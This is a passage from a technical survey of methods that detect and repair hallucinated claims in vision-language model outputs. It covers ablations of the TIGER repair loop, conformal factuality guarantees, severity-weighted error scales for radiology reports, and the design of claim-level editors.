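Results by question type on MMHal-Bench are only partly consistent with these weaknesses. TIGER's BERTScore fell slightly on counting questions, from 0.788 to 0.774, and on attribute questions, from 0.796 to 0.778. It rose in the other six categories, including relations (0.759 to 0.811). The benchmark has 96 questions in eight categories, so each result is based on only about a dozen. BERTScore also relies on a text encoder, so it may barely change when an answer goes from "two" to "three". The losses could reflect trouble with numbers and attributes, or just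 chance.

For MMHal-Bench, Zhao and colleagues set TIGER to flag one claim per round and raised $\lambda$ to 1.5. In the example draft, this would make the shared-subject problem worse, because the true claim about the coffee would score 0.75, above all three claims about the dog. But the setting made little difference on the benchmark, where the overall BERTScore was 0.756, compared with 0.753 with the caption settings.

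### Testing the parts of the score

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of TIGER one at a time and measured the results on COCO:

| Version | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.0% | 6.9% | 0.588 |
| Rewrite from all observed facts, without scoring claims | 6.5% | 5.5% | 0.600 |
| No links between claims | 6.3% | 5.1% | 0.610 |
| No conflict term ($\lambda=0$) | 5.8% | 4.2% | 0.628 |
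| Full TIGER | 5.0% | 3.5% | 0.643 |

Both links and conflict seem to help overall, but they hurt the ranking in the worked example, where removing either one would move the dog's colour and posture to the top. Their benefits on typical photos must outweigh this harm. For the conflict term, the difference in CHAIR-s (5.8% against 5.0%) is about as large as the variation between runs. The difference in BERTScore is about five times that variation, so it is better evidence that the term helps.

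The version that rewrites from all the facts did worst, which supports repairing selected claims instead of the whole text. Ranked feedback also did better than unranked text feedback in the earlier comparison. But none of these versions flags the same number of claims at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right claims and how much from asking the model to recheck a few specific ones.

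In the noise tests, TIGER's results barely changed when Zhao and colleagues deleted 30% of the observed facts. Adding facts from other photos, equal to 30% of the list, also did little harm: CHAIR-s rose from 5.0% to 5.3%, and BERTScore fell from 0.643 to 0.637. Adding only 10% had the same effect on CHAIR-s. TIGER may tolerate bad evidence because the model rechecks the image, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or because the exact ranking doesn't matter much.

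Random noise is an easy test in one respect, because a fact from an unrelated photo will rarely support the particular mistake in a draft. The model's own errors are more dangerous because they can appear in both lists.

### The repair budget

TIGER limits both the share of claims it flags in each round, $\alpha$, and the number of repair rounds, $T$. It puts all the flagged claims into one prompt, so flagging fewer of them doesn't reduce the number of model calls. TIGER makes one call to write the draft and one to list the facts in the image, then two per round to extract the text's claims and repair the text, for a total of $2+2T$.

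| Setting | Model calls | Time per caption | CHAIR-s | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1 | 38.5 s | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Three rounds | 8 | 133 s | 5.5% | 0.651 |
| Five rounds | 12 | 199.3 s | 5.0% | 0.643 |
| Stop when the average risk stops falling | 7.4 on average | 123 s | 6.0% | 0.637 |

Three rounds look better than five for most purposes. They take a third less time and give a slightly higher BERTScore, and the difference in CHAIR-s is within the variation between runs.

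More rounds of repair can make captions worse. On Clotho's sound recordings, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of a caption's sound events that a separate audio model had not detected. This share was 80.3% without repair and about the same after one or two rounds, then fell to 75.7% after five rounds and rose to 78.6% after seven. The share of claims flagged per round, $\alpha$, mattered less. For any $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the share of undetected events was between 75.2% and 75.8%.

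Flagging a fixed share of claims also can't adapt to the number of errors. Because TIGER rounds up, it flags at least one claim per round even in a perfect caption. A correct draft with eight claims would get ten flags over five rounds, each giving the model a chance to change a correct claim. In a draft like the example, where half the claims are wrong, one round can reach at most two of the four errors. Sanogo and Ardiccioni's method instead stops once the model's uncertainty about its response is low enough or has stopped changing. This can leave a good draft alone, but someone still has to set the threshold for low uncertainty.

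## Choosing a cut-off with a statistical guarantee

TIGER flags a fixed share of the claims, while Kestrel and R-CoV use thresholds that their developers set by hand. Users can't tell from any of these rules how many false claims will remain in the output. Conformal methods instead use a calibration set, a few hundred responses in which someone has marked each claim as true or false, to choose a threshold that keeps errors rare among the remaining claims. If new responses resemble the calibration set, a theorem guarantees a limit on the error rate in those responses too.

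In this section, a high score means that a claim is probably true, which is the reverse of TIGER's risk score. The system keeps claims that score above the threshold and deletes the rest.

### ConfLVLM's guarantee for whole responses

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed this approach for text. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, extended it to images with ConfLVLM, apparently the first system of its kind. ConfLVLM splits a photo's description into claims and uses CLIP to score how well each claim matches the photo.

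For each calibration response, ConfLVLM finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. With 400 responses and a target of 90%, it sorts the thresholds from low to high and uses the 361st. The lowest such threshold for a new response is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 possible places in the order. The chosen threshold therefore has at least a 361/401 chance, or just over 90%, of removing every false claim from the new response.

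On COCO photos, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with at least one error fell from 87.8% to 10.2%. (The paper's abstract calls this an error rate of claims, but the figures count whole descriptions.)

The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because a worse score leads to more deletion. CLIP's score is weak, and the published figures imply that ConfLVLM deleted about nine in ten of LLaVA-1.5's claims when using it. In 57% of cases it abstained, deleting every claim and returning an empty description, which counts as free of errors.

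### How IntroConformal sets its threshold

*IntroConformal* replaces CLIP with the model's own Yes/No probability score. It also limits a different quantity, the average share of false claims among those kept. If $K_k(t)$ is the set of claims that response $k$ keeps at threshold $t$, its error rate is

$$
r_k(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{false claims in }K_k(t)}{\text{all claims in }K_k(t)} & \text{if any claims remain}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if none remain.}\end{cases}
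$$

A response that keeps four claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 0.25, but ConfLVLM's strictest setting would count it as a complete failure.

*IntroConformal* tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold. For each one, it averages the error rates of the $n$ calibration responses to get $\hat R(t)$. It then adds a margin, since these responses may happen to be easier than future ones, and accepts the threshold if

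$$
\hat R(t)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\alpha .
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. The method uses the lowest threshold that passes, because that threshold deletes the fewest claims.

With $n=400$ and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 10/800}=0.054$. To meet a target of 0.10, the measured error rate must be at most 0.046. More calibration responses shrink the margin, but slowly. This table gives the highest measured error rate that passes, with and without a correction for trying 20,000 thresholds:

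| Calibration responses | Margin | Highest passing rate | Margin with correction | Highest passing rate with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.107 | none | 0.247 | none |
| 200 | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.175 | none |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.124 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.022 |
| 4,000 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.061 |

With fewer than 116 calibration responses, the margin alone exceeds 0.10, so no threshold can pass even if the set contains no errors. This probably explains why abstention in the paper's tests fell sharply between 100 and 200 responses and then levelled off.

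For LLaVA-1.5, the chosen threshold was 0.940, and the method deleted claims that scored below it. If the model gave the false claim "there are three trucks" a score of 0.75, the claim would be deleted. In a description of three baseball players, the method kept four true claims that scored between 0.947 and 0.972, and deleted the false claim that each player was holding a bat (0.619). In the pizza example, it deleted false claims about cups (0.696) and a person in the background (0.385), but also a true claim about a wine glass on the table (0.927).

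### Why the guaranteed rate is 17%

The margin allows each unsafe threshold up to a 10% chance of passing by luck. *IntroConformal* can test as many as 20,000 thresholds, and by taking the lowest that passes it may pick one of the lucky ones. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. The margin then becomes

$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln(20{,}000/0.1)}{800}}=0.124,
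$$

which is larger than the target of 0.10. So 400 responses can't support a 10% guarantee under this correction, whatever their labels.

*IntroConformal* therefore keeps the original rule, with its limit of 0.046, and gives a weaker guarantee that, with 90% probability, the true error rate is at most 0.046 + 0.124 = 0.170. The paper's tables are for this setting. The measured error rates were much lower than this bound, with 5.4% on LLaVA-1.5's 100 test descriptions.

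*Learn then Test* (2021), the framework on which *IntroConformal* builds, also describes fixed-sequence testing, which might have justified the 10% figure with the same data. The developer fixes a list of thresholds in advance, say from 0.99 downward, and tests them in order until one fails. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct for the length of the list. However, the procedure can stop at a threshold that fails even though a lower one would pass.

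That can happen because stricter filtering sometimes raises the error rate. If a response keeps three claims and one is false, its error rate is 33%. Deleting one of the true claims raises it to 50%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) has a simpler calibration rule with a smaller margin, but it requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. Without that condition, the true error rate can exceed the target by almost any amount.

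*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reviews one way to restore the condition, which is to give each response the highest error rate it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. With 400 responses, the limit on this adjusted rate would be about 0.098 instead of 0.046. But if a response's highest-scoring claim is false, the response's adjusted rate is 100% at every threshold that keeps that claim, however many true claims are also kept. The resulting guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas *IntroConformal*'s holds for at least 90% of them. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof uses the condition only to establish that the calibration is stable, so the condition could be dropped if stability were established another way.

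### Empty answers and lost claims

These are the results on COCO photos:

| Model | Empty answers, ConfLVLM | Empty answers, IntroConformal | False claims that IntroConformal deleted | Share of its deleted claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% | 97.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 23% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 51% | 13% | 94.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 0% | 85.2% | 19.4% |
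| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 0% | 79.4% | 11.6% |

*IntroConformal* leaves far fewer answers empty on these photos than ConfLVLM does. The comparison isn't exact because the two methods limit different error rates, but they were almost equally strict on LLaVA-1.5, with 90% of ConfLVLM's answers and 91% of *IntroConformal*'s containing no false claim, counting empty answers as correct. Among the non-empty answers, about 24% of ConfLVLM's and about 12% of *IntroConformal*'s had an error. But when LLaVA-1.5 described specific birds, cars and dogs, *IntroConformal* left more answers empty than ConfLVLM did (78% versus 61%).

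Counting an empty answer as correct can make a guarantee much easier to meet. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested conformal filtering on text answers from GPT-6 Luna. On one set of 60 questions, 65% of the answers were fully supported before filtering. With a target of 95%, the reported figure, which counts empty answers as correct, rose to about 98%. But only 17% of the answers still had any content, and 89% of those were fully supported. Out of 100 questions, that works out to about 15 sound answers, 2 with an error and 83 blanks. To expose this, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting both the share of answers that aren't empty and the accuracy of those answers.

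The last column of the table, which *IntroConformal* reports as precision, is the share of deleted claims that were false. For LLaVA-1.5 it was 41.4%, so nearly 59% of the deleted claims were true. For Qwen3-VL, more than 88% were true. Precision is lower for Qwen3-VL partly because it is the better model and makes fewer false claims, so a strict threshold has fewer to catch. ConfLVLM shows the same pattern on GPT-4o-mini, where its published scores imply that only about one deleted claim in twenty was false.

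About a third of LLaVA-1.5's original claims were false, so the figures in the table imply that *IntroConformal* deleted roughly 77% of the model's claims, including about two-thirds of the true ones. It deleted about half of Qwen3-VL's claims.

Much of the deletion from Qwen3-VL's descriptions seems to have been needed only to prove that they met the 10% target. About 8% of the model's claims were false before filtering, so the unfiltered descriptions may already have met it. But with 400 calibration responses, the measured rate had to fall to 4.6% to prove this. With 4,000, the limit would be 8.3% before any correction for multiple thresholds, and the method might have been able to keep nearly every claim.

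The threshold is also a poor rule for choosing which claims to edit, because nearly nine in ten of the Qwen3-VL claims it would send to an editor need no change.

### The comparison with Woodpecker

*IntroConformal* reports that it filtered 97.4% of the false claims in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, compared with 59.1% for Woodpecker. It left 91% of responses free of false claims, compared with 41% for Woodpecker. The Woodpecker figures come from a test that Li, Yan and colleagues ran on 100 photos.

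Neither measure penalises a method for deleting true claims, so a program that returned nothing would score 100% on both. Deleting 77% of the claims at random would remove about 77% of the false ones, which beats Woodpecker. ConfLVLM's 95.3% is less impressive than it looks, because ConfLVLM deleted about 91% of all claims. *IntroConformal*'s 97.4% is better evidence of an informative score, because it is well above the 77% expected by chance. Woodpecker tries to correct a description and keep the rest, so a fair comparison would also count the true claims that each method preserves.

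### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies only when new inputs resemble the calibration set, so a threshold calibrated on COCO photos carries no guarantee for X-rays or invoices. In tests on text, Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee was not robust to changes in the type of input or to distractors. Li, Yan and colleagues suggest updating the calibration set periodically, giving older examples less weight, and using a separate check to catch unfamiliar kinds of input.

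Even with similar inputs, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Suppose nine in ten photos show streets, with an error rate of 5%, and the rest show kitchens, with an error rate of 50%. The average is 9.5%, which meets a 10% target, although half the claims about a typical kitchen are false. Li, Yan and colleagues raise the same concern about groups of patients.

The guarantee also requires the model to stay the same. In *IntroConformal*, the model both writes the claims and scores them, so fine-tuning or an update can change both, and the developer has to calibrate again. This is a particular problem with commercial services that update their models. Someone could also craft an image that pushes the model toward answering "Yes", and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

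Finally, the labels must be sound. To test this, *IntroConformal* flipped some of LLaVA-1.5's calibration labels at random and measured the results against the original labels:

| Labels flipped | Threshold | Error rate on test photos | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0.964 | under 0.1% | 77.1% |

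The guarantee held, but the output became much less useful. Most claims above the threshold are true, so randomly flipping 5% of the labels mainly turns true claims into apparent errors. This adds nearly five percentage points to the measured error rate, which may not exceed 4.6% in total, so the method has to raise the threshold.

Real labels already contain some noise. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for the bird, car, dog and invoice images, and a human annotator who checked 372 of them disagreed with 14%. If those disagreements are mostly random mistakes by GPT-5.4, they could explain much of the abstention on these tasks.

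Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the labelling model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the description, it marks the resulting false claims as true. The measured error rate is then too low, and the method could choose too low a threshold. A test set labelled by the same labelling model would not reveal the problem.

### From a list of claims to finished text

The guarantee applies to the list of kept claims, because that is what the calibration measures. In ConfLVLM's last step, a language model merges the list into a paragraph. The model is instructed to reuse the original words and not to generate new claims, but nothing checks whether the paragraph meets those instructions.

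Suppose the list for the example photo is "There is a man", "The man is holding a coffee" and "The man is beside trucks". A model could turn this into "A man drinks his coffee while waiting beside his trucks." The sentence adds that he is drinking, that he is waiting and that the trucks are his. These claims were never scored or checked against the threshold, so the bound on the list does not limit how many of them are false.

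Mohri and Hashimoto explicitly assume that the merged text is correct exactly when every claim on the list is correct. They suggest showing the list alongside the text so that users can check it. Their theorem can also cover the merged text directly, without this assumption, but annotators would then have to judge the merged version of each calibration response at every threshold that changes it, which is much more work than labelling each claim once.

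Replacing a claim raises the same problem as merging, because an editor's correction, such as "there are two trucks", is a new claim. Scoring it and applying the old threshold would be a sensible check, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the correction, because the calibration set contained only claims from drafts.

In *CEBC*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) calibrate an object detector's confidence threshold on a small held-out set, then revise or remove mentions of objects that the detector doesn't support. They report lower CHAIR scores with caption quality maintained or improved. The calibrated threshold determines which detections count as evidence, so bounding errors in the edited caption would still require calibration on edited captions.

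## Weighing claims by the harm an error would do

A risk score like TIGER's leaves out the damage an error would do. One way to include it is to multiply the chance of error by a harm weight. Suppose one claim gives the colour of a shirt in a photo, and another, in an X-ray report, rules out a fracture:

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shirt is red. | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
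| There is no fracture. | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| There is no fracture. | 5% | 20 | 1.00 |

A system with time to check only one claim would check the shirt if the fracture's weight were 5 and the fracture if it were 20, with the switch coming at a weight of 8.

The product also depends on having a real probability. If the chance of a missed fracture is 10% rather than 5%, the product doubles, just as it would if the weight doubled. Most verifier scores are good only for ranking, and a model's stated confidence can be worse than that. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. One of them, Qwen2-VL, reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained a hallucination.

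### Clinical error scales

Radiology has detailed scales for how much an error matters. Most of them compare a generated report with a radiologist's reference report for the same image.

RadFact, from *MAIRA-2* (2024), gives every finding the same weight. It splits the generated and reference reports into single findings and checks each one against the other report. Its logical precision is the share of generated findings that the reference supports, and its logical recall is the share of reference findings that the generated report supports. Missing a collapsed lung lowers recall as much as missing a harmless variation in a rib.

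Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, divide errors into two grades. A language model counts the findings on which the reports agree, then counts six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and an omitted comparison. It marks each error as clinically significant if it could change a medical decision, and as insignificant otherwise. The score is

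$$
\text{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{significant errors}},
$$

or 0 if nothing matches. Insignificant errors don't affect it. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives a clear case of a significant error, a tumour reported as 4 cm when it measures 8 cm.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, replace the two grades with numerical weights:

| Finding | Weight | Example |
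|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | tension pneumothorax (trapped air pressing on the lung and heart) |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | lung nodule |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | extra rib in the neck |
| Expected or benign | 0 | age-related wear in the spine |

The score is the weight of the matched findings minus the weight of the invented ones, divided by the total weight in the reference, provided the details of the matched findings are right and the result isn't negative. Suppose the reference lists a tension pneumothorax with a weight of 1 and an extra rib with a weight of 0.25. A draft that misses only the rib scores 1/1.25 = 0.8, and one that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. RadFact would give both drafts a recall of 0.5.

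CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they write down. But a normal finding can be the most important one in the report. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" answers the question. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) treats leaving it out as a critical error. It sorts errors into four tiers (critical, urgent, notable and routine) and counts those in the top three, without assigning a number to each tier.

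Weights bring the scores somewhat closer to radiologists' judgement. Baharoon and colleagues compared plain and weighted error counts with the number of significant errors that six radiologists had found in the same reports. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across four sets of 50 reports, τ was 0.72 to 0.74 for plain counts and 0.77 to 0.80 for weighted ones, with widely overlapping margins of error. The radiologists only sorted errors into significant and insignificant, so this test can support discounting trivial errors, but not counting an urgent finding exactly twice as much as an actionable one.

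Radiologists disagree about which errors are significant. Ostmeier and colleagues report that the six in that dataset differed from one another by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report. Corbière and colleagues had two radiologists read each of 300 CT reports into which a language model had inserted errors. The radiologists' agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.69 on the total number of errors but 0.40 on the number of significant errors. The inserted errors were all meant to be significant, but of the errors the radiologists logged, they rated only 29% as significant.

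Some agreement figures overstate how well automatic graders match human ratings. Wang and Li report that a judge model's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings in 97.1% of cases. Their scale has only three levels, so a judge that always chose the middle one would score 100%. Baharoon and colleagues report exact agreement on CRIMSON's four levels of 75.4% to 81.6% across three radiologists, but only for errors that both the radiologist and the program had found.

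### Checking findings against the X-ray

A reference report is available in a benchmark but not for a new patient, so a repair system has to check the draft against the image. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this. It receives an X-ray and one finding, predicts whether the finding is real, and draws a box where the finding should be. To create the training data, a program took findings from real reports and reversed them, changed their locations or swapped them for others, which produced over 27 million examples.

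The model distinguished real findings from false ones with 90% to 94% accuracy on four datasets. Its error scores for seven report generators agreed almost perfectly with scores based on the true findings (a concordance of 0.997), but these appear to be averages over many images, which can agree even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The model can't detect findings that a report leaves out, a limitation Mahmood and colleagues leave to future work.

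In *FactCheXcker*, Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also correct the report, concentrating on the position of breathing tubes, which accounts for 78% of the measurements in the generated reports they studied. If a draft gives the distance between the tube's tip and the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, a language model writes a short program to measure it again. Specialised image models locate the two points, and the system updates the sentence, or removes the mention of the tube if it finds no tube in the image.

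Across 11 report generators, the average error fell from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm. (The paper reports this as a 135% improvement, but the error fell by 57%.) Ten generators improved, while RadFM's error rose from 0.65 cm to 1.04 cm. When the system failed, it was most often because it measured the wrong tube.

The harm from a measurement error depends on whether it crosses a threshold as well as on its size. FactCheXcker counts a tube as correctly placed at 3 to 7 cm. Reporting 5.4 cm instead of 5 cm doesn't change that assessment, but reporting 3.2 cm instead of 2.8 cm makes a badly placed tube look fine to the doctor. Heiman and colleagues hard-coded this range because GPT-4o mini was unreliable at judging whether a number was above or below a threshold.

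FactCheXcker edits a report only if the draft mentions a tube, so it can't add one that the draft omitted. Heiman and colleagues also ran it on every image. It then found more of the omitted tubes, but precision dropped significantly because it also added tubes that weren't there.

### What deletion removes

Deleting a true detail from a photo caption usually does little harm, but deleting one from a radiology report can leave a patient untreated. A report stripped of its findings also reads like a report on a healthy patient, whereas an abstention at least shows that something is missing.

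In *CheXPoT*, Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026) describe a system that splits a chest X-ray report into statements and runs an image classifier that gives a yes or no for each of 14 labels, such as "pneumothorax" or "no finding". A program written by GPT-4.1 checks the statements against the classifier's results, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites the report to match. The process takes about nine seconds and costs less than a cent. Guo and colleagues tested it on reports that MedGemma-4B wrote for 4,145 X-rays.

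Precision across all labels rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, and recall rose from 28.5% to 52.4%. Recall rose even though the system is designed to remove findings, because "no finding" is itself a label and applies to 3,210 of the images. When the system deletes every false finding from a report on a normal X-ray, the report gains a correct "no finding". If that label is excluded, the published figures imply that recall fell from about 45% to 34%.

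A program that wrote "no finding" for every patient would miss every disease, yet it would score even higher on the combined measures, with a precision of 77% and a recall of 55%.

The results for single conditions are more informative. These approximate counts follow from the published precision and recall:

| Condition | True mentions, before → after | False mentions, before → after | False mentions removed per true one lost |
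|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 32 → 15 | 344 → 28 | 19 |
| Enlarged heart | 100 → 66 | 720 → 218 | 15 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 196 → 99 | 918 → 164 | 8 |

For pneumothorax, the correction helps on balance if missing a case is less than about 19 times as bad as inventing one. For pleural effusion, the limit is about 8 times. CheXPoT sets the classifier's threshold for each condition to maximise F1, which treats precision and recall alike, so the threshold doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of error would be.

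The same reasoning applies to a single claim. Let $p$ be the chance that a reported finding is false, $h_F$ the harm of leaving a false finding in, and $h_M$ the harm of removing a true one. Deleting is better than keeping if

$$
p\,h_F>(1-p)\,h_M,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{h_M}{h_F+h_M}.
$$

If keeping a false finding is as harmful as removing a true one, the system should delete a finding once it is more likely false than true. If removing a true finding is 19 times as harmful as keeping a false one, the system should delete a finding only when it is more than 95% likely to be false. So a high harm weight is a good reason to check a claim, but not necessarily to delete it. For example, the system should send a doubtful pneumothorax finding to a radiologist.

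Combining several models involves the same trade-off. When Wang and Li accepted a finding if any of their six models mentioned it, they reported 32.9% of the absent findings and missed 12.4% of the real ones. Requiring three of the six cut the false reports to 5.4% but raised the missed findings to 53.0%. Giving more weight to the models with better-calibrated confidence resulted in 9.9% false reports and 35.8% missed findings.

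Counting invented and missed findings equally can favour a useless report. Corbière and colleagues compared CT report generators with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the generator made significantly more clinically significant errors than the template, because it added more false findings than true ones. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate. Comparing generators with the template is a fair way to measure how much a radiologist would have to correct, since radiologists often start from such a template. But the template misses every serious illness, so nobody would send it out uncorrected.

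### Severity labels in training

Outside medicine, developers have mostly used severity labels to train models, not to decide which claims in a finished text to repair. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4V grade each false sentence as minor (1 point), moderate (2) or major (3), then trained a smaller model to do the same. A major error fundamentally changes how a reader understands the scene. They used the scores in preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. The average score of the worse answer determines how strongly the model learns to avoid it.

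Ordinary preference training produced most of the improvement, lowering CHAIR-s from 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5 to 6.7%. Training with severity weights lowered it to 5.3%. The average severity score fell from 0.65 to 0.60 on a scale of 0 to 3. GPT-4V assigned those scores, so they aren't independent evidence that people would find the remaining errors less serious.

Averaging also weakens the distinction between major and minor errors. Xiao and colleagues divide the total severity by the number of sentences, so a six-sentence answer gets 3/6 = 0.5 whether it has one major error or three minor ones.

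As a further test in *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the earlier AI-generated labels and answer pairs, without an independent human audit. In two versions, other models first screened the pairs and LLaVA repaired some of the rejected ones. These versions also used a different formula, which requires a larger preference for the better answer when the worse one has more severe errors.

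| Training | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Objects in the image that the description covers (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00% | 15.72% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary preference training | 37.67% | 11.98% | 49.9% |
| Severity weights | 38.00% | 11.74% | 50.0% |
| Severity margin, screened pairs | 36.00% | 10.41% | 49.6% |
| Severity margin, screening prompt with two examples | 40.33% | 12.81% | 50.4% |

Alqahtani and colleagues found that severity weights made almost no difference. One of the two margin versions did better than ordinary training and the other did worse, but the researchers ran each version only once, so the differences may be due to chance. All the trained models covered slightly less of what was in the image.

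The margin was probably too small to matter. The loss for one pair is

$$
L=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta-\lambda\bar S)\bigr),
$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta$ is how much the model's preference for the better answer has grown since training began, and $\bar S$ is the severity divided by 3. With their settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a major error initially pulls on the model only about 2% harder than a minor one. Any real difference between the margin versions and ordinary training is therefore more likely to come from the changed answer pairs. This is a weak test of whether severity should matter in training.

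### Should the weights be fixed?

Fixed weights make a system's priorities explicit and keep its scores comparable. A plain error count is also a choice of weights, because it gives every error a weight of 1. A missed pneumothorax then counts the same as a missed extra rib, though almost nobody thinks they are equally bad.

The weights are hard to choose. Under CRIMSON's weights, missing one tension pneumothorax is as bad as missing four extra ribs, although a tension pneumothorax can kill the patient within hours and extra ribs make little difference. A ratio of several hundred to one might be more realistic, but then the score would depend almost entirely on urgent findings, and most reports have none.

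The same finding can also matter more in one patient than in another. Baharoon and colleagues give calcium in the aorta a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old, because it is expected at that age, but 0.5 in a 25-year-old, because it is potentially actionable. CRIMSON and RadMatch can both adjust weights in this way because a radiology request usually states why the doctor wants the scan.

A general image describer seldom has information about why the user wants a description. The dog asleep at the man's feet in the example photo is a minor detail for someone sorting holiday pictures, but it's the most important detail in the caption for a blind person about to walk past him. The colour of his shirt hardly matters to that person unless they are looking for a friend in red. A single list of weights can't suit both users. A better design would store the chance of error and the type of possible harm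 separately, and let each application set its own weights. A navigation aid could then check every claim about obstacles, even ones that are very likely true.

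## Editing only the flagged text

After a system flags doubtful claims, it has to reword them. Kestrel only has to swap "yes" for "no", but a caption can have true and false words in the same sentence, so a system that corrects captions needs a way to change the false words and keep the rest.

An editor can replace a claim, delete it, soften it or leave it alone:

| Edit | When it fits | Before | After |
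|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | The image contradicts the claim and shows the right value | "three trucks" | "two trucks" |
| Delete | The claim is wrong and the image has nothing to put in its place | "and a brown dog sleeps at his feet" | (nothing) |
| Soften | The image doesn't settle the claim | "there is a dog behind the wall" | "there may be a dog behind the wall" |
| Leave alone | The image supports the claim | "a red shirt" | "a red shirt" |

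Replacing a detail takes more evidence than deleting it. A verifier can reject "three trucks" without determining the right number, but the editor can't change "three" to "two" unless something has counted the trucks. Without a count, the safest edit is to write just "trucks". That is less informative, but the draft already implied it.

Softening a claim doesn't fix it if the image contradicts it. "There may be a dog at his feet" would still mislead the reader, because the photo shows his feet and there is no dog.

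The editor has to delete the draft's three claims about the dog together. Deleting only the colour still leaves a sleeping dog in the draft, and deleting only the word "dog" leaves the sentence ending with "a brown sleeps at his feet". But a dog can exist without being brown, so a wrong colour is no reason to delete a real dog.

### An instruction to change only the listed claims

TIGER relies on its repair prompt to protect the unflagged text. Zhao and colleagues instruct the model to correct a flagged claim that contradicts the input, keep one that the input supports, and remove one that it can neither verify nor replace. The prompt also bans new factual details and allows the model to shorten the text only by removing unsupported flagged claims.

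Suppose TIGER has flagged the three trucks and the dog's existence. Case (a) works well for the trucks, since the model can look at the photo and write "two". The photo also contradicts the claim about the dog, so case (a) applies and calls for a correction, but there is no dog to describe correctly. The prompt mentions removal only in case (c), for claims the model can't verify. Most models would probably delete the dog anyway, but one that followed the prompt literally might replace it with something else, such as "a brown bag lies at his feet". Allowing deletion in case (a) would fix this.

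The ban on new factual details also conflicts with case (a), since "two trucks" is a new detail. No case allows softening a claim, so the edit would have to remove any mention of a dog that might be behind a wall.

Zhao and colleagues write that TIGER keeps each flagged claim's position in the text so that the model can repair the claim locally. But the published prompt includes only the full text and the list of claims, so the model has to find the relevant words itself and then write out the whole response again, up to five times. No step in TIGER compares the unflagged sentences before and after a repair.

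TIGER's convergence theorem does allow for damage to the rest of the text. If $R^{(t)}$ is the total risk score of all claims after round $t$, then

$$
\mathbb{E}[R^{(T)}]\le(1-\alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)}+\frac{\beta+\xi}{\alpha\varepsilon}.
$$

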